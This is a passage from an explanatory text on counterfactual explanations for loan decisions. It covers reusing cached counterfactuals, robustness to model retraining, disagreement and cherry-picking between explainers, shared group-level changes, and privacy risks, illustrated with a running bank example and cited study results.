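The bank can get that evidence from a test set of refused applicants whose cases aren't in the cache. For each applicant, it looks up a match in the cache and also runs the full search to compute a fresh counterfactual. It then marks the match as good if the match passes every step of the procedure, with the actual excess cost used instead of the bound.

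Next, the bank tries different limits on the distance between the two applicants. A wrong acceptance is a bad match that the limit allows, and a wrong refusal is a good match that it excludes. Here are made-up results for 1,000 pairs, of which 720 are good matches.

| Distance limit | Accepted | Wrong acceptances | Wrong refusals | Upper limit on the share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
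| 1 | 300 | 0 | 420 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 520 | 4 | 204 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 750 | 60 | 30 | 9.8% |

A wrong acceptance is worse than a wrong refusal, because it may waste months of an applicant's saving, while a wrong refusal only makes the bank run one unnecessary search. It therefore makes sense to set a maximum rate of wrong acceptances, then choose the widest distance limit that stays within it. A bank that tolerates a rate of 2% would choose a distance limit of 2 here.

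The last column is a 95% confidence bound. It is there because finding no failures in 300 trials doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 300 and no failures, the bound is 0.99%. One failure would raise it to about 1.6%. The same formula gives a tighter final check on an endpoint from CROCO. If the model approves all 500 of 500 fresh noisy copies, the invalidation rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, whereas the bound used in the search can't go below 20%.

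These figures are only as good as the test, and there are several ways to get it wrong.

Pairs that share an applicant aren't independent. A bank could form 300 pairs from 25 people, but they wouldn't be 300 independent trials. It's safer to use each applicant in only one pair.

Choosing the best of several limits on the same data also makes the result look better than it is. To allow for three limits, the bank could divide the 5% by three, which raises the bound for 300 clean trials from 1.0% to about 1.4%. Or it could choose a limit on one set of pairs and test it on another.

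The test pairs must also resemble the matches that the cache will make, so random pairs of applicants are a poor substitute for running the actual lookup. The lookup selects its matches, and *CONFEX* shows how selection can undermine a statistical guarantee. Its explainer uses held-out data to decide when the model is certain enough, and the guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. Counterfactuals break this assumption because a search selects them. In a simulation, the version of the explainer that did not correct for this missed its target, while versions that used only nearby held-out cases met or nearly met it when the neighbourhood was small enough.

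Finally, an average can hide a group for whom reuse works poorly, such as applicants near a point where the closest counterfactual switches from one route to another. The bank can calculate a separate bound for each group, but it needs enough trials in each. If only 20 of the 300 clean trials involved applicants over 60, the bank can claim only that their rate of wrong acceptances is below about 14%.

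## Testing whether a counterfactual survives a change of model or method

A bank can also end up with two counterfactuals for the same person because it has replaced its model or tried two explainers. Suppose Ana's bank retrains. The new model multiplies income by 1.5, adds savings and approves anyone who reaches 110. Ana scores 85, so the bank would still refuse her. Her old endpoint, (56, 22), scores 106, which is also too low. If she had spent two years following the bank's advice to reach it, she would be refused again.

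Cross-model validity measures how often an endpoint avoids this fate. It is the share of endpoints computed for one model that another model, g, also approves:

cross-model validity = (number of endpoints c with g(c) ≥ t′) / (number of endpoints tested)

Here t′ is the threshold of the other model. The test takes one query per endpoint.

### Equally accurate models

Counterfactual advice assumes that the model stays the same while the recipient acts on the advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify this assumption in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, showed that it can cause problems even without new data. Several models are often about equally accurate on the same task, so the choice of model, and therefore of counterfactual,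 is almost arbitrary.

The study computed counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others whose error rates were within 5 percentage points. The models were linear classifiers and random forests, trained on two credit datasets. Two of the three explainers looked for the smallest change to the input, and the third used a generative model to keep the counterfactual similar to real cases. The third explainer's counterfactuals stayed valid more often on almost all the models. They also required larger changes, which is partly unavoidable because limiting the search to plausible counterfactuals can rule out the smallest change.

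One refused applicant's case suggests why plausible counterfactuals survive a change of model. The applicant had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and none 60 to 89 days late. One of the explainers that look for small changes recommended one fewer payment in the 30-to-59-day range and two more in the 60-to-89-day range. The model would have approved this, presumably because of a quirk that an equally accurate model might not share. The generative explainer recommended having no late payments.

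Pawelczyk and colleagues use the term "cost of negative surprise" for the extra distance needed to satisfy a second model. The nearest endpoint that both of Ana's models approve is (60, 20), at a distance of 14.1, compared with 13.4 for the old model alone. An explainer with access to both models could therefore protect her by having her move an extra 0.7. If she goes to (56, 22) first and then learns about the new model, she has to move another 2.2.

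In their survey, Jiang and colleagues treat retraining and equally accurate models as separate problems. Work on retraining typically assumes that the new model has the same architecture and slightly different parameters, while equally accurate models can be of entirely different types. They also note that when a provider combines several models into one decision, a counterfactual for the combined decision may be invalid for some of the models. For example, an endpoint approved by two of three models wins a majority vote, but it loses that majority if the bank replaces one of the two with a model that rejects it.

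### Eight ways to change a model

Many developers now design explainers to produce endpoints that survive a model change, and report how many do. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) argue in *Robust to Which Model Change?* that these scores can't be compared. Each team chose its own changed models for testing, often only one per dataset, and the teams differed on whether to count requests that produced no valid counterfactual.

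Their benchmark gives every explainer the same test. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, then made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change:

- a new random starting point for training
- resampled training data
- deleted training data
- added training data
- some flipped training labels
- different training settings
- a different network size
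- small random changes to the parameters

Six robust explainers and two ordinary ones each produced one counterfactual per case. Kostrzewa and Zięba then tested those same counterfactuals on all the changed models, which no explainer had used.

On average, the changed models gave a different decision from the originals on only about 3% of ordinary test cases. But they gave the unfavorable decision for 32 to 48% of the endpoints from the penalty form of Wachter and colleagues, depending on the dataset. These endpoints tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where a small shift can reverse the decision. So if a bank's new model matches the old one on 97% of applicants, the bank can't conclude that 97% of its stored counterfactuals still work.

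No ranking of the explainers held for every kind of change. One explainer, APΔS, looks for counterfactuals that survive nearly all small random changes to the network's parameters. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random starting point. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different parameters. In the breast cancer networks, an incremental update moved no parameter by more than about 0.008, while networks with different starting points had parameters that differed by more than 0.6. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set APΔS to allow for differences that large, it found no counterfactuals in a small trial.

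This is consistent with the explainer's guarantee, which covers only small parameter changes. Those were the mildest kind of change in the benchmark, altering 0.95% of ordinary predictions, compared with 4.9% for resampled training data.

### Why a robustness score isn't enough

These results are for a wine-quality dataset, averaged over all eight kinds of change. "Survive" is the share of initially valid endpoints that remain valid under the changed models, and "overall" is the share of all requests that lead to a surviving endpoint. "Distance" is the average scaled Manhattan distance per feature.

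| Explainer | How it prepares for a new model | Valid at first | Survive | Overall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty form | It doesn't | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.31 |
| Nearest training example | It doesn't | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0.72 |
| ROAR-LIME | Assumes the worst small change to a simple local copy of the model | 72.8% | 93.1% | 67.8% | 0.41 |
| APΔS | Samples small parameter changes | 100% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 0.24 |
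| BetaRCE | Tests candidates on 32 retrained models | 100% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.53 |
| RobX, balanced | Requires confident approval of nearby points too | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| RobX, strict | Same as balanced, with a higher bar | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.30 |

Judged only by how many endpoints survive, ROAR-LIME is nearly as good as BetaRCE. But more than a quarter of its endpoints weren't valid for the original model, and the survival figure leaves those out. The overall figure includes them:

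overall = coverage × initial validity × survival = 1.00 × 0.728 × 0.931 = 0.678

Coverage is the share of requests for which the explainer returns anything. It was 100% here, but on the breast cancer data APΔS ran out of time on 9.6% of requests. An explainer could raise its survival figure by returning nothing for the hardest cases, so a provider needs to know the coverage too.

The bank also needs to know the distance. The strict version of RobX requires about 60% more change than the balanced version and raises the survival rate from 99.9% to 100%. Better survival doesn't always require a larger change, since APΔS had shorter distances and better survival than the penalty form on this dataset. But only 58.5% of its endpoints survived on the breast cancer data, so a bank would have to test APΔS on its own models before relying on it.

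Kostrzewa and Zięba used only small networks and numerical features, and they didn't consider features that people can't change. Their percentages may not apply to a real lender, but the case for reporting coverage, initial validity, survival and distance separately doesn't depend on those percentages.

### Asking several models to agree

A provider that expects to retrain can train plausible successors in advance and look for an endpoint that most of them approve. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with an explainer called CROCE. It trains 40 models on resampled data and calculates the consensus at each training case x, which is the average probability the models give to the desired decision:

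s(x) = (1/40) Σₖ pₖ(x)

A generative model then learns what cases look like at each level of consensus. To explain a decision, CROCE searches for a small change that leads to a plausible case with a consensus of at least γ. The provider chooses γ and can change it later without retraining anything.

With a γ of 0.7, the share of models that predict approval can differ from 70%. All 40 could give approval a probability of 0.7 and so predict it, or 28 could give it a probability of 1 and the other 12 a probability of 0. CROCE also has no formal guarantee that its endpoint reaches the requested consensus.

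Kostrzewa and colleagues tested it on 30 new models trained on a separate part of the data. The results below are for neural networks on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. For comparison, they include PPCEF, a similar explainer that does not account for model changes.

| | Approved by new models | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 65.4% | 1.79 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 92.9% | 2.20 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 96.6% | 2.56 |
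| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 97.7% | 3.25 |

Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 3.7 percentage points of robustness and increases distance by 16%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.1 points and increases distance by another 27%. For most recipients the second increase hardly seems worthwhile. If the real update is unlike anything in the ensemble, for example because the bank starts using a new feature, the ensemble's consensus may be of little use in predicting whether the counterfactual survives.

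The same experiment shows how much robustness scores depend on the test. On HELOC, 79% of BetaRCE's endpoints survived here, compared with 98% in the eight-change benchmark, which used the same 32-model design for BetaRCE. CROCE wasn't in that benchmark, so its figures can't be compared with the ones for wine quality.

### Different explainers, same model

Explainers can disagree even when the model stays the same. The largest study of this is *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024). Brughmans, Melis and Martens trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. They then explained 200 decisions by each model using ten counterfactual explainers, as well as SHAP and Anchor, which produced 192,000 explanations in total.

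Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the sets of features that n explainers change for one person, and F the set of all features. Two of the study's measures are then

exclusion = 1 − |E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ| / |F|

span = |E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| / |F|

Exclusion is the share of features that someone could keep out of the explanation by choosing the right explainer, and span is the share they could include the same way. With all ten counterfactual explainers available, exclusion averaged 99.6% for both random forests and neural networks, and span averaged 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks.

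The exclusion figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single explainer that changes 3 out of 20 features already excludes 85% of them. Pairwise comparisons are more informative. The study's figures for the random forests give an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.34 between two counterfactual explainers, with a range of 0.08 to 0.93. The highest overlap was between two explainers that both pick a nearby training example.

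Some of this disagreement is trivial. For a 26-year-old woman in a census dataset, one explainer raised a statistical weight from 195,693 to 195,695, and the measures count that as a changed feature. But other differences for the same woman matter a great deal. The model predicted that she earned less than $50,000. To reverse that prediction, two explainers changed only her capital gains, to $8,614, while two others changed her sex and several changed her race. A lender using such a model could hide the role of sex and race by choosing an explainer that leaves them unchanged.

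Brughmans and colleagues found that disagreement depended on the dataset and the type of explainer, but hardly at all on whether the model was a random forest or a neural network. Explainers that aimed for plausibility had a wider span than those that only minimised distance, mostly because they changed more features.

### Choosing the convenient answer

Hinns and colleagues, who illustrate this kind of selection with a story about Alice and Bob, call it cherry-picking and define it formally. A provider's specification consists of its models, its explainers and a rule for ranking their results. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the provider reports it even though the rule ranks another one higher.

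The definition is hard to enforce because a provider can look at the results before it announces the rule. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman has an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The first counterfactual gives her an income of €28,000 and changes her sex. The second gives her an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an extra year of age. The first is closer by number of changed features, with two against three. The second is closer by Euclidean distance on rescaled features, with 1.025 against 1.044. A provider that wants to avoid mentioning sex can announce that it uses Euclidean distance, a rule nobody could object to on its face.

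Even a provider that lies about its rule can go undetected. Hinns and colleagues simulated one that claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided changing sex, relationship or marital status. It ran DiCE with ten random seeds and picked from the results. An auditor who had the code and the seeds and checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but would have found violations in eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding none.

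Quality scores don't help much either. In 25 of 100 comparisons, runs that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than otherwise similar runs that didn't. The researchers recommend that providers fix the ranking rule, random seeds and computing budget in advance, ideally under a sector-wide standard. This would limit the provider's choices, but an auditor who reproduces an explanation still can't tell whether the provider tried other settings without reporting them.

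### More options, or no single reason

Disagreement between counterfactuals can also benefit the recipient. Wachter and colleagues suggested that several different counterfactuals may help people more than the closest one, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* acknowledges that loan applicants can benefit from receiving more than one. Brughmans and colleagues add that a valid counterfactual can't be wrong, because following it changes the decision. They take disagreement between valid counterfactuals as a sign that no single one captures the whole decision.

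The same two counterfactuals can be useful options for an applicant and evidence that neither is the only reason for the decision. Who chooses between them seems to matter most. If the bank sees two routes to approval and shows Ana only one, it has chosen for her without her knowledge. Barocas and colleagues call the power that such explanations give decision makers "unchecked".

Showing every counterfactual can overwhelm the recipient and reveal more of the model than the bank wants competitors to know. A bank that shows only one can still substitute one explainer's result for another's as advice if the recipient could carry out either with similar effort. For an audit, it should keep both results and record which explainer and settings produced each.

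### What a cache should do after an update

If the bank changes only its explainer, every stored endpoint is still valid, and the bank doesn't need to query the model again. It may have to recalculate each endpoint's distance from the original input if the new explainer measures distance differently.

If the bank changes the model, it should first query the new model at the input of the applicant, Ana, because she may no longer need a counterfactual. If the new model still refuses her, the bank queries it at the stored endpoint. If the model refuses the endpoint too, the bank has to compute a new counterfactual.

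An endpoint that is still approved may no longer be a good choice. Suppose instead that Ana's bank keeps its old rule but also starts approving anyone with an income of at least 60. Her endpoint (56, 22) still passes, at a distance of 13.4, but a $10,000 raise would now be enough on its own, at a distance of 10. Testing only the old endpoint wouldn't reveal this closer option.

Sometimes the bank can rule out a large excess cost without a search. If the new score changes by at most L per unit of distance, an applicant with a score of g(x) has to move at least (t′ − g(x))/L to reach the threshold. The excess cost of the stored endpoint is therefore at most

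d(x, c) − (t′ − g(x)) / L

Suppose the bank keeps its scoring rule but lowers the threshold from 100 to 95. Ana is 25 points short of the new threshold, and L, the most the score can change per unit of distance, is 2.24, so she has to move at least 11.2. Her old endpoint is 13.4 away, at most 2.2 farther than necessary. A decision tree has no such L because its output jumps. When no useful L is available, the bank can recompute counterfactuals for a random sample of applicants and measure how much closer the new ones are.

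| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| New explainer, same model | Keep the endpoint and recalculate its cost if the distance measure has changed |
| New model approves the applicant | Tell the applicant, who no longer needs a counterfactual |
| New model refuses the endpoint | Recompute |
| New model approves the endpoint, and the excess cost is within the tolerance | Reuse |
| New model approves the endpoint, but the excess cost is too high or unknown | Recompute |

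These rules are for advice about a future application. To contest the refusal she has already received, Ana needs a counterfactual for the model the bank used to refuse her, even if the bank has since replaced it. The bank should therefore keep the old model, or at least the explanations computed for it, for as long as applicants can challenge the decisions based on it.

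## Adapting stored counterfactuals and giving one to a group

A cache with strict matching rules will often contain no match for a new applicant. The bank can still avoid a full search by altering a stored counterfactual until it fits the applicant, or by finding in advance one change that fits many people.

### Borrowing from a past pair

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, adapt stored counterfactuals. Their method comes from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. They store pairs of real cases that received different decisions and differ in at most two features. They chose this limit because psychologists have found that people learn unfamiliar categories more easily from small differences. Keane and Smyth didn't test the limit on people who receive explanations.

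Such pairs are rare, making up less than 1% of all pairs with different decisions in 19 of 20 standard datasets. This is partly because exact matching treats incomes of $50,000 and $50,001 as different. When Keane and Smyth ignored differences of 1 to 2%, about 11% of the cases in five test datasets had a suitable partner.

Suppose Ana's bank has stored her case, (50, 10), together with that of Gina, an approved applicant at (50, 25) who differs from Ana only in savings. When Ben asks for an explanation, the method works as follows.

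1. **Retrieve** the pair whose refused member is most similar to the new applicant. For Ben, this is Ana and Gina.
2. **Reuse** the pair's pattern. Ben keeps his own value for each feature on which Ana and Gina match, and takes Gina's value for each feature on which they differ. This puts him at (48, 25).
3. **Check** the result with the model. It scores 98, so the bank would refuse him.
4. **Revise** the changed features by trying values from other approved cases, nearest first, until the model approves. If the next one is Hal, at (49, 27), Ben takes his savings figure and lands at (48, 27), which scores 102.

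Ben learns that $17,000 more in savings would be enough, though $16,000 would do. The method borrows from Ana only the choice of which features to alter, not her whole endpoint or her change, and fills in values that real people have. This prevents advice such as adding 0.32 of a bedroom to a house, but it can still produce a combination of values that nobody has.

Keane and Smyth measure coverage as the share of cases for which they can find a valid counterfactual with at most two changed features. Steps 1 to 3 raised average coverage from 11% to just over 40%, and adding revision raised it to almost 94%. On a wine dataset with 6,400 cases, 559 stored pairs were enough to raise coverage from 6% to almost 90%. The new counterfactuals were about 1.2 times as far from their inputs as those in the naturally occurring pairs, or 1.1 times with revision. Choosing the closer result whenever both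 versions worked brought the ratio below 1 on all five datasets.

Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, extend the method by retrieving up to 100 pairs instead of one. This nearly doubled coverage across ten datasets, to over 80% on each. The distance from input to counterfactual, relative to the distance within the stored pair, fell to about a third of what the simplest version gave. It kept falling after coverage had levelled off, so pairs further from the new applicant sometimes produced closer counterfactuals, which a cache that stops at the first valid match would miss.

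Coverage could hardly have doubled from 94%, so the older method must have had lower coverage in the new experiment. One likely reason is a stricter check. When a model has more than two possible decisions, the new counterfactual must get the same decision as the stored one, whereas before, any change of decision was enough. Smyth and Keane also limited the number of stored pairs.

Neither study compares its counterfactuals with the closest possible ones, so it is unknown how much further from the input they are than necessary. The benchmark by Furman and colleagues suggests that the difference can be large. In that benchmark, the 2020 method's counterfactuals resembled the data best but were much further from their inputs than those of other explainers.

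Another option is to show the stored pairs without adapting them. Bayrak and Bach, in *When to Explain?*, prefer this because they consider synthetic cases open to dispute when decisions affect people. Their system retrieves the four most similar pairs and tells the recipient which increases and decreases in the features accompanied a different decision in those pairs. It doesn't query the model to check whether the same changes would alter the decision in the new case.

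### Storing a rule instead of a point

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, adapt stored explanations of a different kind. They speed up Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule that is sufficient for it. For Ana's refusal, such a rule could be "income below 60 and savings below 20". Anchors generates altered copies of the input and uses them to calculate two quantities:

precision = share of the copies satisfying the rule that get the same decision

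coverage = share of all copies that satisfy the rule

It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions until precision reaches a target, here 0.95. Each condition usually raises precision and lowers coverage, and testing the candidates takes many model calls.

A finished rule often fits too few other inputs to be worth storing. Yu and colleagues therefore store an unfinished rule, with a precision of about 0.8, alongside the input it came from. When a similar input arrives, they first replace each feature in the rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, a rule based on the word "best" in one positive text becomes a rule based on "nice" in another. They then add conditions until the rule reaches the precision target.

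For sentiment analysis with Llama 3 8B, the average time per explanation fell from 513 seconds to 59, with 87% fewer samples. The other main tests used models that respond quickly, and the speedup there was smaller, between 1.7 and 2.1 times. The adapted rules for Llama were about as precise as fresh ones but somewhat longer and narrower. The average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. In an additional test with Gemma-2-2B on film reviews, the method was 4.6 times faster, but coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13.

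A rule is easier to reuse than a stored endpoint because only the rule includes a condition for when it applies. The bank can check that Ana's rule covers Ben by comparing two numbers, and it can add a condition if the rule proves too broad.

However, Ben can't learn from an anchor what to change, and Yu and colleagues didn't test counterfactuals. A cache could get the same advantage by storing the conditions under which each counterfactual works, such as the supports proposed by Ignatiev and colleagues. The bank could then see, without querying the model, that Ana's savings-only counterfactual doesn't cover Ben.

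### One change for five applicants

The other approach is to look for changes that work for many people from the start. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, set out the objective for a list C of changes:

coverage(C) = refused applicants for whom some change in C works / all refused applicants

average cost(C) = the average, over covered applicants, of the cheapest change in C that works for them

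The list should have high coverage and low average cost, with at most s changes. These goals conflict, and even choosing the best s changes from a fixed, finite set of candidates is NP-hard. If the list has only one change, its coverage is essentially that change's transfer validity.

Five applicants apply to the original bank, where the score is income plus twice savings and the threshold is 100. The table shows how much larger each applicant's change would be than the smallest change they need to reach the threshold, if the bank gave everyone Ana's change of (6, 12) or Ben's change of (6.4, 12.8).

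| Applicant | Score | Cheapest own change | Excess cost of Ana's change | Excess cost of Ben's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (50, 10) | 70 | 13.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ben (48, 10) | 68 | 14.3 | Doesn't work | 0 |
| Cleo (52, 9) | 70 | 13.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dora (56, 10) | 76 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Eli (79, 10) | 99 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 13.9 |

Ana's change covers four of the five people at a cost of 13.4 each. Ben's covers all five at 14.3 each, compared with an average of 10.5 if everyone makes their own lowest-cost change. The extra cost is largest for Eli. If the bank adds a second change of (0.2, 0.4) for him, the average falls to 11.5 and everyone is still covered.

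Coverage alone doesn't reveal Eli's problem, because he counts as covered either way. *GCFX* (2026), an explainer for models that work on graphs, calculates coverage with a cost threshold. This excludes changes that are too large for anyone, but it wouldn't single out Eli, because the shared change has the same cost for everyone. A limit on excess cost would exclude him. With a tolerance of 1, Ben's change covers only Ana, Ben and Cleo, so its coverage falls from 100% to 60%. This seems the better figure for judging whether a shared counterfactual can stand in for individual ones.

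Average cost can also be misleading because it leaves out everyone the list doesn't cover. A method that helped only Eli would have an average cost of 0.4.

Kavouras and colleagues also show that the best single change for a group may not be the best change for any of its members. Suppose a lender requires an income of at least 60 and savings of at least 20. One applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20, and needs only 10 more in income. Another has an income of 60 and savings of 10, and needs only 10 more in savings. The smallest change that works for both applicants is to increase income and savings by 10 each, which has a Euclidean length of 14.1 instead of 10. A lender that searched only its stored individual counterfactuals would not find this change.

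### Rules for subgroups

AReS, which Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) introduced in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, produces rules with two levels. The outer level specifies a subgroup, and the inner level specifies a starting point and a change. For example, the outer level might be men, and the inner level might be a salary increase from below $50,000 to above that amount.

AReS first sorts numerical features into bins and finds frequent combinations of values. It then selects a set of rules by maximising a weighted sum that rewards coverage and penalises rules that fail, hard-to-change features and large changes. In the experiments it could choose at most 20 rules. Coverage is the number of people who satisfy a rule's conditions, whether or not the change works for them, so failures need a separate measure.

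To estimate how hard features are to change, AReS uses comparisons, since an expert may not be able to put a number on the difficulty of getting a raise but can compare it with opening a bank account. If p is the share of comparisons in which experts judge feature i harder to change than feature j, the costs β satisfy

p = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated these comparisons at random, so their cost figures don't reflect what real people find difficult.

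With a neural network, the rules worked for 99% of the people with unfavourable predictions in a dataset on reoffending and 78% in one on German credit. With a random forest on the same credit data, they worked for only 40%. Results in later tests were often worse. In the 2026 benchmark by Furman and colleagues, AReS changed the decision for only 17% of cases in a census dataset. The tests used different models and settings, but AReS evidently doesn't always find changes that work for most of a population.

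### One direction, individual step lengths

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, argue that a fixed change forces a choice between leaving people out and making everyone move as far as the worst-placed person. They share only the direction, δ, and let each applicant move as far along it as they need to:

x′ = x + kδ

The explainer samples random directions of equal cost and keeps the one that covers the most people. It then tries up to 1,000 values of k for each person and reports the smallest that works. For the five applicants, the direction (1, 2) is ideal because it gets everyone approved at their own lowest cost. Ana and Cleo take 6 steps, Ben 6.4, Dora 4.8 and Eli 0.2.

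Directions also work for categories, although nobody can be 40% of the way to a permanent job. GLOBE-CE gives a person's current category a 1 and every other category a 0, adds kδ, and chooses the category with the highest total. Someone in category i therefore switches to the category m with the largest value in δ once

k > 1 / (δₘ − δᵢ)

As k grows, more people switch, all to the same category. In one example from the German credit data, changing applicants' account status covered 81% of people at an average cost of 1.00. Also changing telephone and employment raised coverage to 94% and the average cost to 1.12.

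Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS on four datasets. For a neural network trained on HELOC, the home-equity credit dataset, GLOBE-CE covered 93% of people in under five seconds, while AReS covered 5% after almost three hours. But for gradient-boosted trees on HELOC, a single GLOBE-CE direction covered only 58% of people, and three directions covered 80%.

### A short list of fixed changes

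The five applicants share a direction but have four different step lengths, so they need four different letters. Kavouras and colleagues object that a large population could need as many as one letter per person. Their framework, GLANCE, instead returns a limited number of fixed changes. One of its two versions, C-GLANCE, works in three stages.

1. It sorts the refused applicants into many small clusters and generates several different changes that would get the centre of each cluster approved.
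2. It merges clusters until only s remain, each time choosing the pair with the smallest sum of two distances, one between the cluster centres and one between the average changes.
3. From each remaining cluster's candidates, it picks the change that works for the most members.

The second step can group people in different circumstances if similar changes would help them. Each person can then choose the easiest change on the list that works for them. The other version, T-GLANCE, uses a decision tree to divide people by features that the provider can select, and assigns one change to each branch. This makes it easier to publish which change each group should make.

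The table shows results for gradient-boosted trees with a limit of four changes. Fast AReS is a quicker version of AReS, and Group-CF is another explainer for groups. A cost of 1 means changing one category or moving a numerical feature by one bin out of ten.

| | German credit, coverage | German credit, cost | HELOC, coverage | HELOC, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 51% | 1.0 | 8% | 1.2 |
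| Group-CF | 100% | 5.8 | 78% | 5.6 |
| GLOBE-CE | 77% | 1.1 | 28% | 12.5 |
| C-GLANCE | 100% | 1.1 | 99% | 20.0 |
| T-GLANCE | 99% | 1.3 | 96% | 24.9 |

C-GLANCE does very well on German credit. On HELOC, it covers almost everyone, but at an average cost of 20. Ley and colleagues treated 10 as the highest feasible cost. By that standard, many of the people C-GLANCE covers probably couldn't make the changes it recommends.

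The newer benchmark by Furman and colleagues confirms that GLANCE can match the validity of individual counterfactuals with a few shared changes. The counterfactuals GLANCE produced resembled the data less, because a change designed for the centre of a group can push members at the edge into unusual combinations of values. T-CREx, another subgroup method, gave closer and more plausible counterfactuals but had very low success rates.

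### Widening a counterfactual to protect privacy

Methods that reuse real cases can expose the people in them. Suppose the bank shows Ana the complete record of an approved customer as her counterfactual. If she recognises the customer from their age and job, she also learns their income and savings. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. Keane and Smyth's method reveals less because it copies at most two values.

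Goethals and colleagues propose preventing the attack with k-anonymous counterfactuals, which replace exact values with ranges wide enough to include at least k people. Suppose k is 3 and the bank has approved customers at (56, 22), (54, 24) and (60, 20). The smallest ranges that include all three are an income of 54 to 60 and savings of 20 to 24.

The ranges also include combinations that the model rejects. For example, an applicant who aims for the lowest values, (54, 20), scores 94. Goethals and colleagues therefore check the ranges with a measure they call pureness, the share of cases within the ranges that get the desired decision. Here the rejected combinations form a triangle with an area of 9, out of a total area of 24, so the pureness is 15/24, or 62.5%. All three customers in the ranges are approved, so checking only their records would not have revealed the rejected combinations.

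A bank that wants a pureness of 100% could raise the lower limits, but it would then need other customers within the new ranges. It could also keep the ranges and warn the applicant that some combinations don't qualify. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested the effect of making the output of several explainers 2-anonymous. In most cases this protected sensitive features better but greatly reduced validity.

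Counterfactuals protected against linkage may still reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) examines this risk by adapting attacks designed for synthetic data, because explainers and synthetic data generators both produce cases similar to the training set. A provider that widens its counterfactuals to hide individual records should therefore test for this risk separately.

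### Cheaper options and consistent advice

The main objection to group advice is that it can keep people from finding smaller changes that would also work. Suppose the bank also approves any income of at least 65. Dora, at (56, 10), now needs only a $9,000 raise. Ben's change has a size of 14.3. Even if the step length were chosen for Dora, following the shared direction would take a change of size 10.7 and require extra savings. The advice would work, so she might never discover that the raise alone was enough. Participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments mostly followed the counterfactual they received even when a faster plan existed.

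One argument for giving a group the same list of counterfactuals is that consistency is valuable in itself. *Fair Recourse for All* describes two applicants with similar finances. One is told that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score, with no mention of salary. A shared list would at least show both the same options.

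Shared rules can also help auditors. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model under which people of one race had to change twice as many features as other people. Of the participants who saw AReS rules, 90% noticed a bias, compared with 20% of those who saw averages of individual explanations. In a follow-up with a logistic regression model, the two groups noticed a bias equally often.

Auditors can misread a rule if they don't know how many people it applies to. Ley and colleagues built a model that was biased against women but made it harder, on average, for rejected men to reverse the decision. Seven of the eight participants who saw AReS rules thought the required changes were biased, but none described the bias correctly. Of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output, which also showed how many people each change covered, seven described it correctly. The samples are small, but publishing the number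 of people each rule covers is an easy precaution.

Consistency can leave people worse off if the provider achieves it by raising the cost of the easier advice. In *Explain it in the Same Way!*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tried to equalise the cost of counterfactuals between two groups, defined by sex or race. Their method draws a random cost from the worse-off group, and its search penalises counterfactuals that cost less. They tested it on three datasets with three models each, and with closest counterfactuals the median cost rose for both groups in all nine comparisons. For a decision tree that predicted crime rates, the medians rose from 1.52 and 1.06 to 1.61 and 1.52, which narrowed the gap from 0.46 to 0.09 but left neither group better off. For logistic regression on credit data, the medians were already almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.97, and rose to 1.62 and 1.65.

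Amgoud and Cooper consider the theoretical trade-offs between individual and global counterfactuals poorly understood, so a bank has little general theory to rely on. It can still use both. It can publish a short list of changes for everyone and tell each applicant which of them work and how far each would move them. It can also offer an individual search to anyone for whom the listed changes may be unnecessarily large. The bank can find these people without a search by using the earlier lower bound on how far an applicant has to move. For Eli this bound is 0.45, so a shared change that moves him 14.3 might be far more than he needs.
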